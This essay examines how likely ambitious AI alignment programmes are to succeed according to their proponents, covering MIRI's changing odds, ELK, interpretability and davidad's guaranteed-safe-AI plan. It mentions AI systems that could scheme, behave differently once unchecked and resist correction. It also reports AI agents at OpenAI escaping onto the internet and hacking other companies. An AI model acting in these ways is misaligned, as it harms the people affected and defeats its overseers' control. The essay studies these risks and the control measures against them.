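# How likely ambitious AI alignment programmes are to succeed, according to their own proponents

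## The research programmes and what a stated chance of success means

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people who build them. Developers today shape a model largely by running it on tasks, rewarding outputs that look good and penalising outputs that look bad. A model that has only learned what earns reward can give the same outputs as one that has acquired its developers' aims, as long as people can check those outputs. It may behave differently once the work becomes too difficult for people to check, and by then it may be capable enough to prevent anyone from correcting it.

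Most alignment research tries to narrow this gap gradually, with better training data, monitoring and testing. A few programmes aim to close it altogether. Some of their proponents, the people who lead, fund or work on them and argue for them in public, have given estimates of their chance of success, which we call self-estimates.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that took up AI alignment in the early 2000s, gave an early account of what solving it would involve. *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) names three challenges: to create an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, to specify beneficial goals formally, and to make sure the agent helps its programmers improve its design, since the first version will contain mistakes. MIRI's researchers also wanted a theory that explains why confidence in the system is justified, and would not have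 been satisfied with a working system that only seemed to meet all three challenges.

An ambitious programme aims at the whole problem, or at a core from which the rest would follow, and most of its value depends on full success. An unfinished proof of safety, for example, gives no assurance, whereas a monitor that catches only half of a model's sabotage attempts is useful as soon as it is built.

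### Four ambitious programmes

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what agents, goals and reasoning are. MIRI gave its 2014 agenda this name in 2016. Typical topics are how a machine should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not had time to prove, and how it could trust a successor more capable than itself. According to a 2025 review of technical AI safety by the consultancy Arb Research, the goal is an account of alignment that holds whatever a mind is made of, then proofs of the conditions every aligned system must meet, and eventually a design that stays safe while it examines and changes itself.

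Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI to report what it internally represents as true, even where humans cannot check. It was the subject of the first technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit. ARC sees the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. If ELK were solved, a supervisor could ask a system whether it had noticed that it was being tested, or whether its plan had a hidden flaw, and get an answer that matched its internal representation. ARC has since concentrated on mechanistic explanation, which means explaining a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings rather than from a sample of its outputs.

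Guaranteed safe AI would provide a mathematical guarantee about what a system does. It needs a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the world model. If all this worked, people could use software or a control system made by an AI they did not trust. They could also contain a dangerous AI with a gatekeeper that lets through only actions proven to meet the specification. The guarantee is relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, a system with a valid proof could still have unacceptable effects.

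Ambitious interpretability aims to understand fully how neural networks work. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues that such understanding would settle questions that a model's outward behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming against its developers. He argues that it would also show whether an alignment method works for the right reasons and is therefore likely to keep working on future systems. Gao reports progress towards this goal. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen of a model's attention heads (the components that move information between words) to explain one simple behaviour. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen much smaller parts, in models specially trained to be easy to interpret. However, every existing technique scores zero on the field's strongest measures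 of understanding.

Arb Research labels each project in its review by the case it targets, from average to worst, and puts all four programmes under the worst case. It labels as average-case the routine work of adjusting models based on their outputs, which it estimates occupies more than 500 full-time staff. That work relies on assumptions listed in the review, including that deception will be hard for models. The four programmes try to do without such assumptions, which would make them very valuable if they succeeded but is also a large part of why they may fail.

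How much success they need is disputed. A commenter on Gao's essay asked what "full" understanding could mean. The commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail inside a large model, and that answering even one question perfectly would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might change the answer. If researchers settle for answers that are merely more robust than before, it is unclear why the work should still be called "ambitious". This seems a fair challenge, and it affects the odds because a looser definition makes success more likely but less valuable. A quoted probability is therefore ambiguous unless it comes with a definition of success.

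### What a probability means for something that happens once

A 10% chance that a research programme will succeed is a degree of belief, or credence. It cannot be a frequency over repeated trials, because a programme such as ARC's runs only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a person who is 80% confident of something as having a credence of 0.8 in it, and links credences to action through betting. Someone whose credence in a programme's success is 0.1 should be willing to pay up to $10 for a ticket that pays $100 if it succeeds. The link is loose, since a person who hates gambling may refuse a good bet, but it gives the number a more definite meaning than general doubt.

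Degrees of belief have to be coherent, which means they follow the rules of probability. In the encyclopedia's example, someone with a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial would pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket on its denial. Exactly one of the tickets will pay $100, so that person is certain to lose $5. A proponent who puts success at 10% therefore has to put failure at 90%, and has to revise both as evidence comes in. These rules put few limits on the starting figure, though, and subjective Bayesians accept any starting figure that is coherent. On that view, two researchers can give the same programme a 1% and a 50% chance of success without breaking any rule of probability, so judging which figure is better requires something besides coherence.

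In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman put together a team to write a textbook on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

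Suppose one of the teachers had added, "and I'm 90% sure of that upper limit." The 90% would be a degree of belief. To check whether to trust it, one could collect everything the teacher had ever claimed with 90% confidence, about textbooks, weather or elections, and count how much of it came true. If about nine claims in ten did, the teacher is well calibrated. A single late textbook would prove little, because one claim in ten should fail. Philip Dawid pointed out in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that this test requires neither repeated trials under constant conditions nor a "true" probability behind each forecast. It can therefore be applied to forecasts about alignment programmes, even though no two programmes are alike. A proponent's 10% should likewise be read as a degree of belief, not as a measurement of a hidden quantity in the programme.

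Calibrated forecasts can still be useless for choosing between projects. In a field where one project in twenty succeeds, a forecaster who gives every project a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish the more promising projects from the rest.

The team had estimated two years by reasoning from the details of its own project, such as the outline, the chapters written and the time they had taken. Kahneman and Amos Tversky later named this kind of estimate the inside view. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also ranked the team slightly below average. His answer gave the team an outside view, which is an estimate based on how often and how fast similar projects have succeeded. Those projects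 are the estimate's reference class. Given Fox's evidence, the teacher's 90% should have fallen to almost nothing. Fox had known all this beforehand but had still written down a number close to everyone else's.

The book took eight more years, and no school ever used it. Kahneman blames the inside view's failure partly on extrapolation from the first chapters, which were easier than the later ones and written when the team's commitment was near its peak. He also blames the many ways a plan can go wrong, each too unlikely to foresee. He calls the close match between Fox's forecast and the outcome a fluke, and claims only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies. Fox could think of comparable curriculum teams, but nobody has yet finished an alignment programme, so anyone who wants an outside view of one must first decide what it resembles.

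### What turns on the figure

A chance of success is most clearly useful to funders, who can use it to compare grants. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropy that funds much alignment research, chooses grants by expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is 500, the two grants are equally good by this measure.

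If the second grant's chance of success were 1%, with its cost and the benefit of success unchanged, its expected value would fall to 50 deaths prevented, a tenth of what it was. The expected cost of preventing one death would rise from $2,000 to $20,000. To match the safe grant's expected value, success would have to prevent 50,000 deaths.

In conversation, 10% and 1% sound similar because both mean that a project will probably fail. The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2016 that it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail" if the expected value was high enough. That phrase covers both a grant with a 9% chance of success and one with a 0.1% chance, though for the same payoff the first has ninety times the expected value. A similar drop higher on the scale, from 60% to 51%, reduces it by only 15%.

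The tenfold fall assumes that a failed attempt achieves nothing. If a failed attempt still prevented 100 deaths through its by-products, the grant would prevent an expected 590 deaths at a 10% chance of success and 149 at 1%, about a fourfold drop. The more ambitious a programme is, in the sense that its value depends on full success, the more closely that value follows the stated probability and the more harm a wrong figure does.

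A change in the stated chance of success does not always change a funding decision. Coefficient Giving sets a minimum expected return, or bar, for its grants. If the bar were 200 deaths prevented per million dollars, the risky grant would clear it at any probability above 4%, so whether the chance was 10% or 6% would make no difference to approval. Coefficient Giving's staff also make their own forecasts of the odds of success, rather than relying only on the applicant's, and track how those forecasts turn out. The funder suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic.

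Researchers deciding where to work make a similar calculation, but with years of their lives instead of money. A 10% chance of solving most of the problem may be better than a near-certain small improvement, while a 1% chance may not be. Critics use these figures to argue that the money and talent should go elsewhere, or that nobody should build more powerful AI while relying on a plan that its own proponents expect to fail.

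Gao concedes that full understanding of neural networks "might not even be possible" but defends the attempt as a big bet with a payoff that is hard to beat. That may be right, but the value of a bet also depends on its chance of success, which the size of the payoff can't settle. The commenter's complaint about trying for something wonderful and "probably impossible" is about that chance.

Proponents who have published a chance of success give widely different figures: near zero at MIRI, about 10% at ARC, and better than even from John Wentworth, a researcher in agent foundations.

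1. Establish the success event, meaning the exact outcome whose probability the proponent gives, with its deadline and conditions.
2. Where proponents publish premises and dates but no odds, as in guaranteed safe AI, work out what those premises and dates commit them to.
3. Take the figure apart into the chance of the technical result, the effect that result would have on the danger, and the part of the success that would not have happened without the programme.
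4. Test it against what the programme has delivered so far and the time it has left.
5. Ask whether anyone's estimates of this kind can be calibrated, given how few have come due.
6. Allow for motives that push a figure up or down, such as the wish to recruit or the wish to warn.
7. Combine what remains with the estimates of people outside the programme.

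## Establishing what the number is a chance of: MIRI from 2013 to today

A proponent who gives a programme a 10% chance of success might mean that its researchers will solve a mathematical problem, that AI companies will adopt their method, or that humanity will survive. The same programme could have very different odds of each. Five questions help to establish which one a figure refers to:

1. What outcome counts as success? Progress on a research problem is much likelier than a safe superhuman AI.
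2. By when? A solution that arrives after the first dangerous system is too late, so most alignment estimates have a deadline even when nobody states it.
3. Given what conditions? The chance of success if governments slow AI down may be far higher than the chance of success outright.
4. Achieved by whom? Somebody solving alignment is at least as likely as one particular group solving it.
5. Compared with what would have happened anyway? A group that solves a problem a month before its rivals would have solved it has succeeded but changed little.

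Since 2013, people have attached figures from "maybe 50%" down to "0%" to MIRI and its cause. MIRI's leaders became more pessimistic over that time, but part of the apparent fall comes from changes in what the figures were chances of. Reading them as a single series therefore exaggerates how much hope the institute lost.

### "Medium probability" in 2013

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued that the organisation had a "medium" probability of success. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* (2013), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Peter Hurford asked what the estimate was based on and how Yudkowsky defined success. Hurford was comparing MIRI with other causes donors might support.

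Yudkowsky gave two definitions of success. The obvious one was to build a "friendly" AI, his term for a superhuman AI that reliably benefits people. Under the second, he would feel he had not let MIRI's donors down if others reused its work after it closed, or if far-future histories recorded that MIRI had mattered. This is much easier to meet, because a small institute could influence whoever eventually solved alignment without coming close to building a friendly AI itself.

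He argued for "medium" on the grounds that alignment was neglected. One more person adds little when many are already working on a problem, but he thought almost nobody was working on this one. He argued that if alignment were an ordinary mathematical problem, people would expect paid researchers to make progress on it, and that its importance was no reason to expect less progress.

A commenter called Furcas replied that progress was not the same as success. Researchers would get only one attempt at a friendly AI, and they were racing against people with the easier task of building a powerful AI of any kind. Getting 80% of the way would not help if everyone died first. Furcas seems right, since neglect is a reason to expect results but does not show that they will be sufficient or arrive in time.

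Furcas was then asked, more narrowly, how likely MIRI is to have been valuable if the future does turn out well, and answered, "More than 10%, definitely. Maybe 50%?" This is the highest figure in the discussion, although Furcas thought MIRI would probably fail.

These views are consistent. Suppose, hypothetically, that Furcas gave humanity a 5% chance of a good future. The chance that the future goes well and that MIRI helped would be 0.50 × 0.05 = 0.025, or 2.5%. If one person quotes the 50% and another quotes the 2.5%, they appear to disagree by a factor of twenty, although both are describing the same beliefs. Apparent agreement can mislead in the same way. Someone else who says 50% but gives humanity an 80% chance of a good future has an overall figure of 40%, sixteen times as high as Furcas's in this example.

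The chance that MIRI saves the world is even lower than 2.5%, because the futures in that 2.5% include some that would have gone well without MIRI. If MIRI's help was decisive in one in five of those futures, the chance is 0.5%.

Carl Shulman, a research fellow at MIRI, took Furcas's answer to mean that if humanity survived, MIRI would probably be decisive, and he thought that probability far too high. He listed several ways things could go well without MIRI. For example, if a few dozen people could solve AI safety within 50 years, then a few hundred AIs of roughly human ability, running 1,200 times faster, should manage it in under a month. The wider AI community could also mobilise once the danger became visible. Wei Dai, another participant, doubted that AIs good at technical work would be equally good at the philosophical parts of the problem, and pointed out that people would have almost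 no time to check work done at that speed.

Shulman still thought MIRI was worth funding. He believed that it had reduced the risk of catastrophe, though by less than ten percentage points, and that a charity of its size could justify its budget with a much smaller reduction than that. He valued a 10% chance of averting such a catastrophe at trillions of dollars. He and another commenter found that they had been using different thresholds. The other commenter had been counting MIRI as valuable if it merely brought other people to the problem a few years early, which makes a high figure much easier to defend.

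It is hard to establish what would have happened without MIRI, even in hindsight. Scott Alexander's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014) discusses the ethics board that Google planned for its AI work. Two of the people expected to make Google listen to the board, Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, were among MIRI's largest donors. Alexander wanted to give MIRI some of the credit but admitted that Thiel and Tallinn might have done exactly the same if they had never heard of it.

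An organisation's work can also make things worse. Dai worried that some of the problems MIRI had chosen, such as decision theory, would help people to build powerful AI sooner. If so, a donor would have to weigh the chance of success against the chance of harm. Yudkowsky did not expect the work to do net harm, and thought that researchers should mostly keep private any results that sped up AI.

### Whether donors need a number

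When Furcas asked why he thought MIRI's odds were not low, Yudkowsky replied that he did not know how to estimate "heroic probabilities". He argued that any even-handed test that ruled out friendly AI as impossible would also have ruled out Google and Apple, as well as some of his own smaller feats, such as writing a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction and using it to recruit medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

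Yudkowsky was willing to call his approach "heroic epistemology", though he considered it simply correct reasoning for the circumstances. It means working on the hardest part of the problem one can see, without relying on someone else to perform a miracle or spending effort on whether people like oneself usually succeed. He argued that plans change and success comes by routes nobody foresaw, which only people who have stayed with the problem will be in a position to take.

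Shulman objected that MIRI was asking people for money and time they could use elsewhere, and that they needed an estimate of MIRI's chance of success to choose well. That estimate would have to account for when powerful AI would arrive, whether MIRI's research would be relevant, and how much of it others would do anyway. The alternatives he listed included investing the money until better opportunities appeared, improving society's ability to forecast, and preparing for engineered pathogens.

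Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion, "No they don't." He said donors could ask which plan was more likely to lead to an acceptable outcome without estimating any plan's absolute probability.

This works, for example, for a donor choosing between two alignment groups that can succeed only if powerful AI is at least twenty years away. The chance of that multiplies both groups' odds equally, so the donor can ignore it. But it matters when the alternative is defence against pathogens, which could save lives even if AI arrived sooner. A donor making that choice needs at least a rough absolute estimate of MIRI's odds. Yudkowsky answered that if AI is going to kill everyone, working on pathogens amounts to hoping that somebody else will deal with AI. That makes the case for MIRI depend on a high probability of doom, which Shulman did not accept.

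They also disagreed about how much a track record can show. Shulman thought that, despite the statistics, a strong enough early record could justify expecting a young scientist to do work worthy of a Nobel Prize. He would need far more evidence to expect ten such achievements from one person, because nobody had ever managed that, and he thought MIRI's plan required something comparable. He was not impressed by the fan fiction as a precedent, because Yudkowsky had tried several other methods and most had produced nothing.

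Yudkowsky asked Shulman to name the least impressive achievement that would prove his way of estimating wrong. Shulman proposed that independent AI researchers compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of people with similar credentials, without knowing whose work was whose where possible. He also suggested that MIRI list what it planned to attempt over the next one, three and five years, so that he could pick an item and make a prediction. Yudkowsky thought academics were terrible judges of anything short of overwhelming evidence, and did not expect MIRI to win them over before the world ended.

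This was a reasonable worry about academics, but it left donors with only the word "medium" and their trust in Yudkowsky to go on. A researcher may be able to do good work without estimating the odds, but that does not mean donors can do without an estimate. Shulman had the stronger argument on this point.

### What "medium" turned out to mean

Nate Soares, then running MIRI, faced the same question in 2016. He thought the phrase came from old arguments about "Pascal's mugging", a decision theory puzzle in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward in return for your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, you should hand the wallet over according to a simple expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky did not want anyone to support MIRI because of that kind of calculation. According to Soares, Yudkowsky was contrasting tiny probabilities, like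 those of winning a lottery, with probabilities such as 1% or 10% that can sensibly guide a strategy.

In that context 1% counts as medium. It is about three million times a single ticket's chance of winning the Powerball jackpot. But few donors who read "medium probability of success" would guess it might mean 1%.

Soares also gave his own estimate, writing that MIRI's odds were not "stellar" but that he was comfortable putting them above 1%. He defined success as ensuring that the first designs for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across the board) would be easy to align, so the work has to be ready before AI scientists settle on those designs. He did not say how much of the success would have happened without MIRI. He guessed that humanity's overall probability of success was fairly low, with wide error bars.

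Soares was much more optimistic about research progress. In 2015 he had named five large open problems and hoped for serious progress on any of them within five years. His colleague Scott Garrabrant soon developed logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Soares counted it as serious progress on two of the five problems, and perhaps three. MIRI could therefore beat its research targets while its leader still thought the outcome that mattered was unlikely, which was the distinction Furcas had drawn.

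### From above 1% to near zero

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort from agent foundations to new alignment projects with much more engineering. Soares wrote in December 2020 that this push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. MIRI spent the next two years looking for a replacement.

In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment and should aim to "die with dignity" instead. He wrote that doubling the chance of survival would only take it from "0% to 0%". The post appeared around April Fools' Day, but he had said much the same in earnest a few months earlier, when he wrote that he saw no way out "through hard work alone".

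His 0% is a rounded figure, and his unit of "dignity" only works if the actual figure is above zero. He measures dignity as the base-2 logarithm of the odds of survival, meaning the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. Doubling any tiny chance therefore adds about one point, or "bit". Raising the chance of survival from 0.01% to 0.02% counts for as much as raising it from 0.1% to 0.2%, although the second saves ten times as many lives in expectation. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when the odds are terrible, but it is less useful to a funder, who needs to know which of those two improvements is on offer.

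Yudkowsky reached his near-zero figure partly by discounting heavily for unforeseen problems. He thought that in a field this unfamiliar, a plan that seemed to have a 40% chance of working had no real chance, and even one that looked certain to him might work only half the time. In 2013, he had said that he could not estimate such chances. By 2022 he had seen nearly a decade more of failed attempts, which is real evidence, but people could also use his 2013 argument about Google and Apple against his 2022 figure.

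The best-known MIRI statements refer to different outcomes:

| Who and when | Figure | What it is a chance of |
|---|---|---|
| Furcas, 2013 | Above 10%, maybe 50% | MIRI having been valuable, if the future goes well |
| Soares, 2016 | Above 1% | MIRI ensuring that the first AGI designs are easy to align |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | About 0% | Humanity surviving |
| MIRI, 2024 | "Very unlikely" | The whole alignment field progressing fast enough to prevent extinction |

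Furcas's figure is conditional on a good future, so it is compatible with any of the others, however unlikely they make that future seem. Soares's and Yudkowsky's figures are harder to reconcile. If MIRI had a better than 1% chance of making the first AGI designs easy to align, humanity's chance of survival should have been near that or higher. Soares and Yudkowsky are different people, but Yudkowsky's own view had also changed. He recalled in 2022 that he had worked hardest when humanity's chance of survival seemed to be around 50%. This is much better evidence of lost hope than a comparison with Furcas's figure, because it compares the same person's estimates of the same outcome.

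In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans until people understood it far better. Bourgon thought such policy efforts were also "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. MIRI chose its new strategy by ranking plans without publishing odds for any of them, the method Yudkowsky had recommended to donors in 2013.

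Bourgon gave a rough deadline by reporting MIRI's autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, whose median forecast put AGI nine years away. He also said alignment research might still succeed if policy gave it enough time, so an estimate conditional on that could be more hopeful.

MIRI's leaders have not always agreed about how much more time would help. Soares has written that alignment is roughly as hard as other sciences that people have mastered, and that he was pessimistic because almost nobody was working on the difficult parts. Yudkowsky has said that today's civilisation would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work. By 2024, both thought that people should first find ways to make themselves more intelligent. Two researchers who agree that the present course is nearly hopeless could still give very different odds of success if governments halted AI for half a century.

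### Did MIRI generalise from its own failure?

Bourgon's "very unlikely" applies to the whole alignment field, most of which never used MIRI's methods. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI has funded, argued that this kind of pessimism came partly from MIRI's choice of tools. She wrote that its researchers had relied on logic and causal networks and mostly ignored learning theory, the mathematics of how systems improve with data. They had also recruited people who shared their assumptions, which she suspected had led to groupthink. When their approach stalled, they concluded that the problem was close to intractable. She thought researchers would more likely than not have a good theory of deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, within a decade.

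Yudkowsky rejected her account. He replied that MIRI had deliberately worked on problems with formal standards sharp enough for inexperienced researchers to recognise a wrong answer. This may be a good defence of the choice, but if MIRI chose its problems partly because they made good training, its failure to solve alignment that way is weak evidence about the chances of people who chose theirs differently.

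A commenter on the 2024 update made a related point from the history of physics. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step, because they were too attached to older notions of space and time. By the commenter's count, only 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches to alignment, and many of them shared the same background, so the field could look stuck until someone arrived with better concepts. Dai had thought in 2011 that MIRI was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, and he now suspected it was overconfident that nobody could.

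These objections weaken Yudkowsky's 0% more than they weaken the claim that success in time is unlikely. His pessimism was also based on work outside MIRI. He had looked at the plans of Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, and at Chris Olah's attempts to read the inner workings of neural networks, and expected neither to be ready before someone built a lethal system. His disagreement with Kosoy is therefore partly about when AGI will arrive, since a theory that takes ten years would be ready in time if AGI is twenty years away but not if it is five.

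Kosoy gave a rough "success probability" of 30% and said she had not put much effort into calibrating it. She did not specify whether this was the chance that her research would work or the chance that humanity would survive by any route, so it is unclear how far she and Yudkowsky disagreed.

### MIRI's present position

The outcome MIRI would now count as success is mainly political. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the agreement that MIRI's governance researchers want. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban the largest AI training runs, track the specialised chips needed for them and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. The halt could last for decades. The researchers call preventing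 superintelligence until its risks are under control "the only acceptable solution", because they believe AI developers are not on track to solve alignment first.

Scher and colleagues believe that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments put it in place today, but they acknowledge that the political will to do so does not yet exist. Their confidence in the design is therefore not a forecast that the plan will succeed, since someone could be 90% confident that the agreement would be technically sufficient and still give the whole plan a 1% chance.

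It would also be hard to work out MIRI's share of the credit. If governments signed such an agreement, it would be after pressure from many scientists, politicians and campaigners, and perhaps after a frightening accident. MIRI's staff contribute evidence and publicity. For instance, a memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures as evidence that China is willing to negotiate. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written by Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Duncan Sabien for the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts how AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet that summer and hacked other companies. Events like these could bring an agreement closer whether or not MIRI existed.

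Hurford's question came up again in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (December 2025), where a reader asked which past projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what they implied about the odds of future ones. Sabien, speaking for himself, called the agent foundations work a "slam dunk at the time" because it had produced good research and ideas that others still use. Yudkowsky had written in 2022 that MIRI "didn't solve AGI alignment". Both statements can be true, since the work met the looser of his two definitions from 2013 but not the stricter one.

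Sabien could offer no useful comparisons for future projects, because MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had tried before. He described a range of unusual efforts, each with a small chance of working, and accepted that donors who wanted something more measurable should give less. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the appeal raised $3.4 million, a little over half its target. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million.

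## Reading programmes that give premises and dates but no odds: guaranteed safe AI

MIRI's leaders described their chances with a word or a rough figure. Most proponents of guaranteed safe AI have instead published plans and dates. A reader can judge the odds of such a plan by listing everything that has to be true for it to work, including conditions its author never calls assumptions, and then checking which of its dated steps happened on time. The result is at best an upper limit on the probability, because a plan cannot be more likely to succeed than the least likely condition it depends on.

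The most detailed plan of this kind comes from David Dalrymple, a software engineer and researcher who goes by "davidad". He set out the first version, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022, and later ran a £59 million British government programme that grew out of it.

### Four technical hypotheses and a political condition

Kolly and Segerie explained the plan in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* in 2023, after discussing it with davidad, who also proofread their post. AI systems slightly below human ability would help people write the world model and safety specification. Another AI would learn to act inside the model, and a verifier would try to prove that this AI's behaviour met the specification. People would then use the proven system for a task big enough to end the period in which one badly designed AI could cause a catastrophe.

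Kolly and Segerie list four hypotheses that the plan depends on:

- **Scientific sufficiency.** People can build a world model accurate enough that behaviour proven safe in the model is also safe in reality, and cheap enough to run that an AI can train on it.
- **Deontic sufficiency.** People can write a list of limits that rules out catastrophe without formalising everything they value.
- **Model-checking feasibility.** Software can prove bounds on how well the AI will respect those limits.
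- **Time-bounded optimisation.** Developers can train an AI to finish its task and shut down by a deadline, for example by making its reward negative once time runs out.

Davidad expected the world model to be among the largest scientific projects in history, but cheaper than the Large Hadron Collider. He didn't think it depended on unsolved physics, because an AI that passed the checks would be too cautious to interfere with particle experiments. The model could therefore start at quantum chemistry and work up to larger scales. It would still have to cover many scales, each with its own theories, and nobody can simulate even one room molecule by molecule.

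The model would also have to cover risks to which nobody can assign a probability. Davidad's tool for this was infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop. It uses a set of probability distributions and evaluates a plan under the worst of them. Kosoy estimated that only three people fully understood her main writings on it, which is a problem for a project that needs experts from every science to check its work.

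Davidad defended deontic sufficiency by comparing it to protecting your hearing, which you can do without understanding music if you keep the volume below 80 decibels. He thought the limits needed to hold for only a few weeks, until someone found a better solution. Kolly and Segerie worried that people might rely on a partial list for decades while the AI carried out a task with enormous influence.

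The evidence on model checking was mixed. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022, but they worked only in simple environments for agents that act over time. The time-bounded hypothesis would provide a shutdown timer, which is less useful than a shutdown button but may be much easier to build.

Davidad thought all four hypotheses were plausible and that the plan would work if they held. He also expected people to discover any false hypothesis before deploying the system, so the attempt would fail without causing a disaster. "Plausible" is no more precise than MIRI's "medium", since people use it for chances as different as 20% and 80%.

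The plan also had a political condition. Kolly and Segerie pointed out that the leading AI companies would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. Since the work needed helpers close to human ability, the halt would have to come when the temptation to race ahead was strongest. This condition wasn't among the four hypotheses, but it was the first one davidad gave up. Nate Soares of MIRI had been more doubtful about davidad's technical hopes, but thought the plan might be feasible if they came true.

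A sceptic who had discussed the plan with davidad reviewed Kolly and Segerie's post and disagreed with davidad about the world model, the proofs and the politics. The reviewer found the comparison with the Large Hadron Collider very implausible, and doubted that anyone could use this approach to run a provably safe robot factory, which seemed close to the minimum an AI must do to be useful. Most of the technical work so far had gone into mathematical foundations. The reviewer instead wanted small prototypes of the hardest parts, built early because the reviewer expected them to fail. This is good advice whoever is right about the factory, because prototypes would provide better evidence than more argument about what is plausible.

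### Checking the roadmap

Kolly and Segerie's post includes a roadmap for the case in which everything happens as fast as possible:

| Stage | Target date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early research projects | Third quarter of 2023 | Mostly not done on time |
| First projects inside AI companies | Fourth quarter of 2023 | Skipped in favour of public funding |
| AI companies formally agree to invest more in the plan | Late 2024 or 2025, and 2028 at the latest | Public money and a joint paper instead |
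| An international consortium builds the system | 2029 | Davidad no longer considers the necessary coordination feasible |

The early dates were best cases, so missing them is weak evidence against the plan. The 2028 and 2029 dates were deadlines, and neither has passed. Davidad chose 2029 because a consortium that started later would look like a slowdown to people who wanted AI to advance quickly. The plan could still fail well before either deadline if he no longer believes in the deadline's purpose.

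One of the post's two co-authors later reviewed progress and found the plan on track politically but not technically. A large team of mathematicians was working on the common language for world models, and language models were learning to write formal models without special effort from the programme. However, nobody had built the planned software for guiding proof searches, or an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", a toy demonstration in a video game. The co-author called the lack of prototypes the main reason for not recommending this kind of work to policymakers, and thought the plan would probably not be ready in time.

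The missing demonstration may have been less well defined than it sounded. A commenter who had studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy for half a year had no idea what such a game could be, and reported that Kosoy couldn't guess either. If the people best placed to recognise the game can't describe it, it is hard to judge whether the milestone has been met or missed.

The co-author called the third stage "almost here" because davidad had millions in public funding and prominent researchers had signed a joint paper. That was generous, since the roadmap had asked for AI companies to commit to the plan. On a stricter reading, davidad had found another way to fund the research, but the most important condition was still unmet.

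### How the British programme changed

The public money came from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original aims, which included developing a gatekeeper AI to keep other AIs within agreed limits. By the end of the programme, Dalrymple hoped to show in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, that AI with mathematical guarantees could outperform existing methods.

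He divided the work into three areas, each meant to answer an objection. The first was to build tools for writing models and checking proofs, because some people say that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. The second, machine learning, was to train AI systems that provably met their specifications, in answer to the charge that this could never compete economically. The third was to put such systems to use, because many people doubted that anyone would choose them over ordinary AI.

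Dalrymple also explained how a demonstration in one field might lead to worldwide safety. He modelled two rivals who each choose between using advanced AI only with guarantees and using it without restriction. Their choice depends partly on how many years the restricted period would last and what share of unrestricted AI's economic value they could earn during it.

If the period lasts ten years and restricted AI earns about 17% of the full value, a rival that accepts the restriction keeps about 66% of what aligned but unrestricted AI would have given it. At the thesis's discount rate of 5.33% a year, value that starts in ten years is worth 59% of value that starts today, and restricted AI earns 17% of the other 41% in the meantime (0.59 + 0.17 × 0.41). Dalrymple thought people in 2024 expected something more like 30 years and 3%, which by the same calculation leaves 23%. In his model, neither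 rival wants to cooperate on those terms, but at ten years and 17% each does best by cooperating as long as the other does too.

He wanted the programme to convince people that the restricted period could last less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of unrestricted AI's value. These thresholds are more useful than the word "plausible" because people can compare them with later estimates.

The model also includes a 50% chance of an AI accident, the figure Dalrymple argued a person should use if they have the least possible confidence either way. This is a neutral starting value for a calculation, not his estimate of the danger, let alone of his programme's chance of success.

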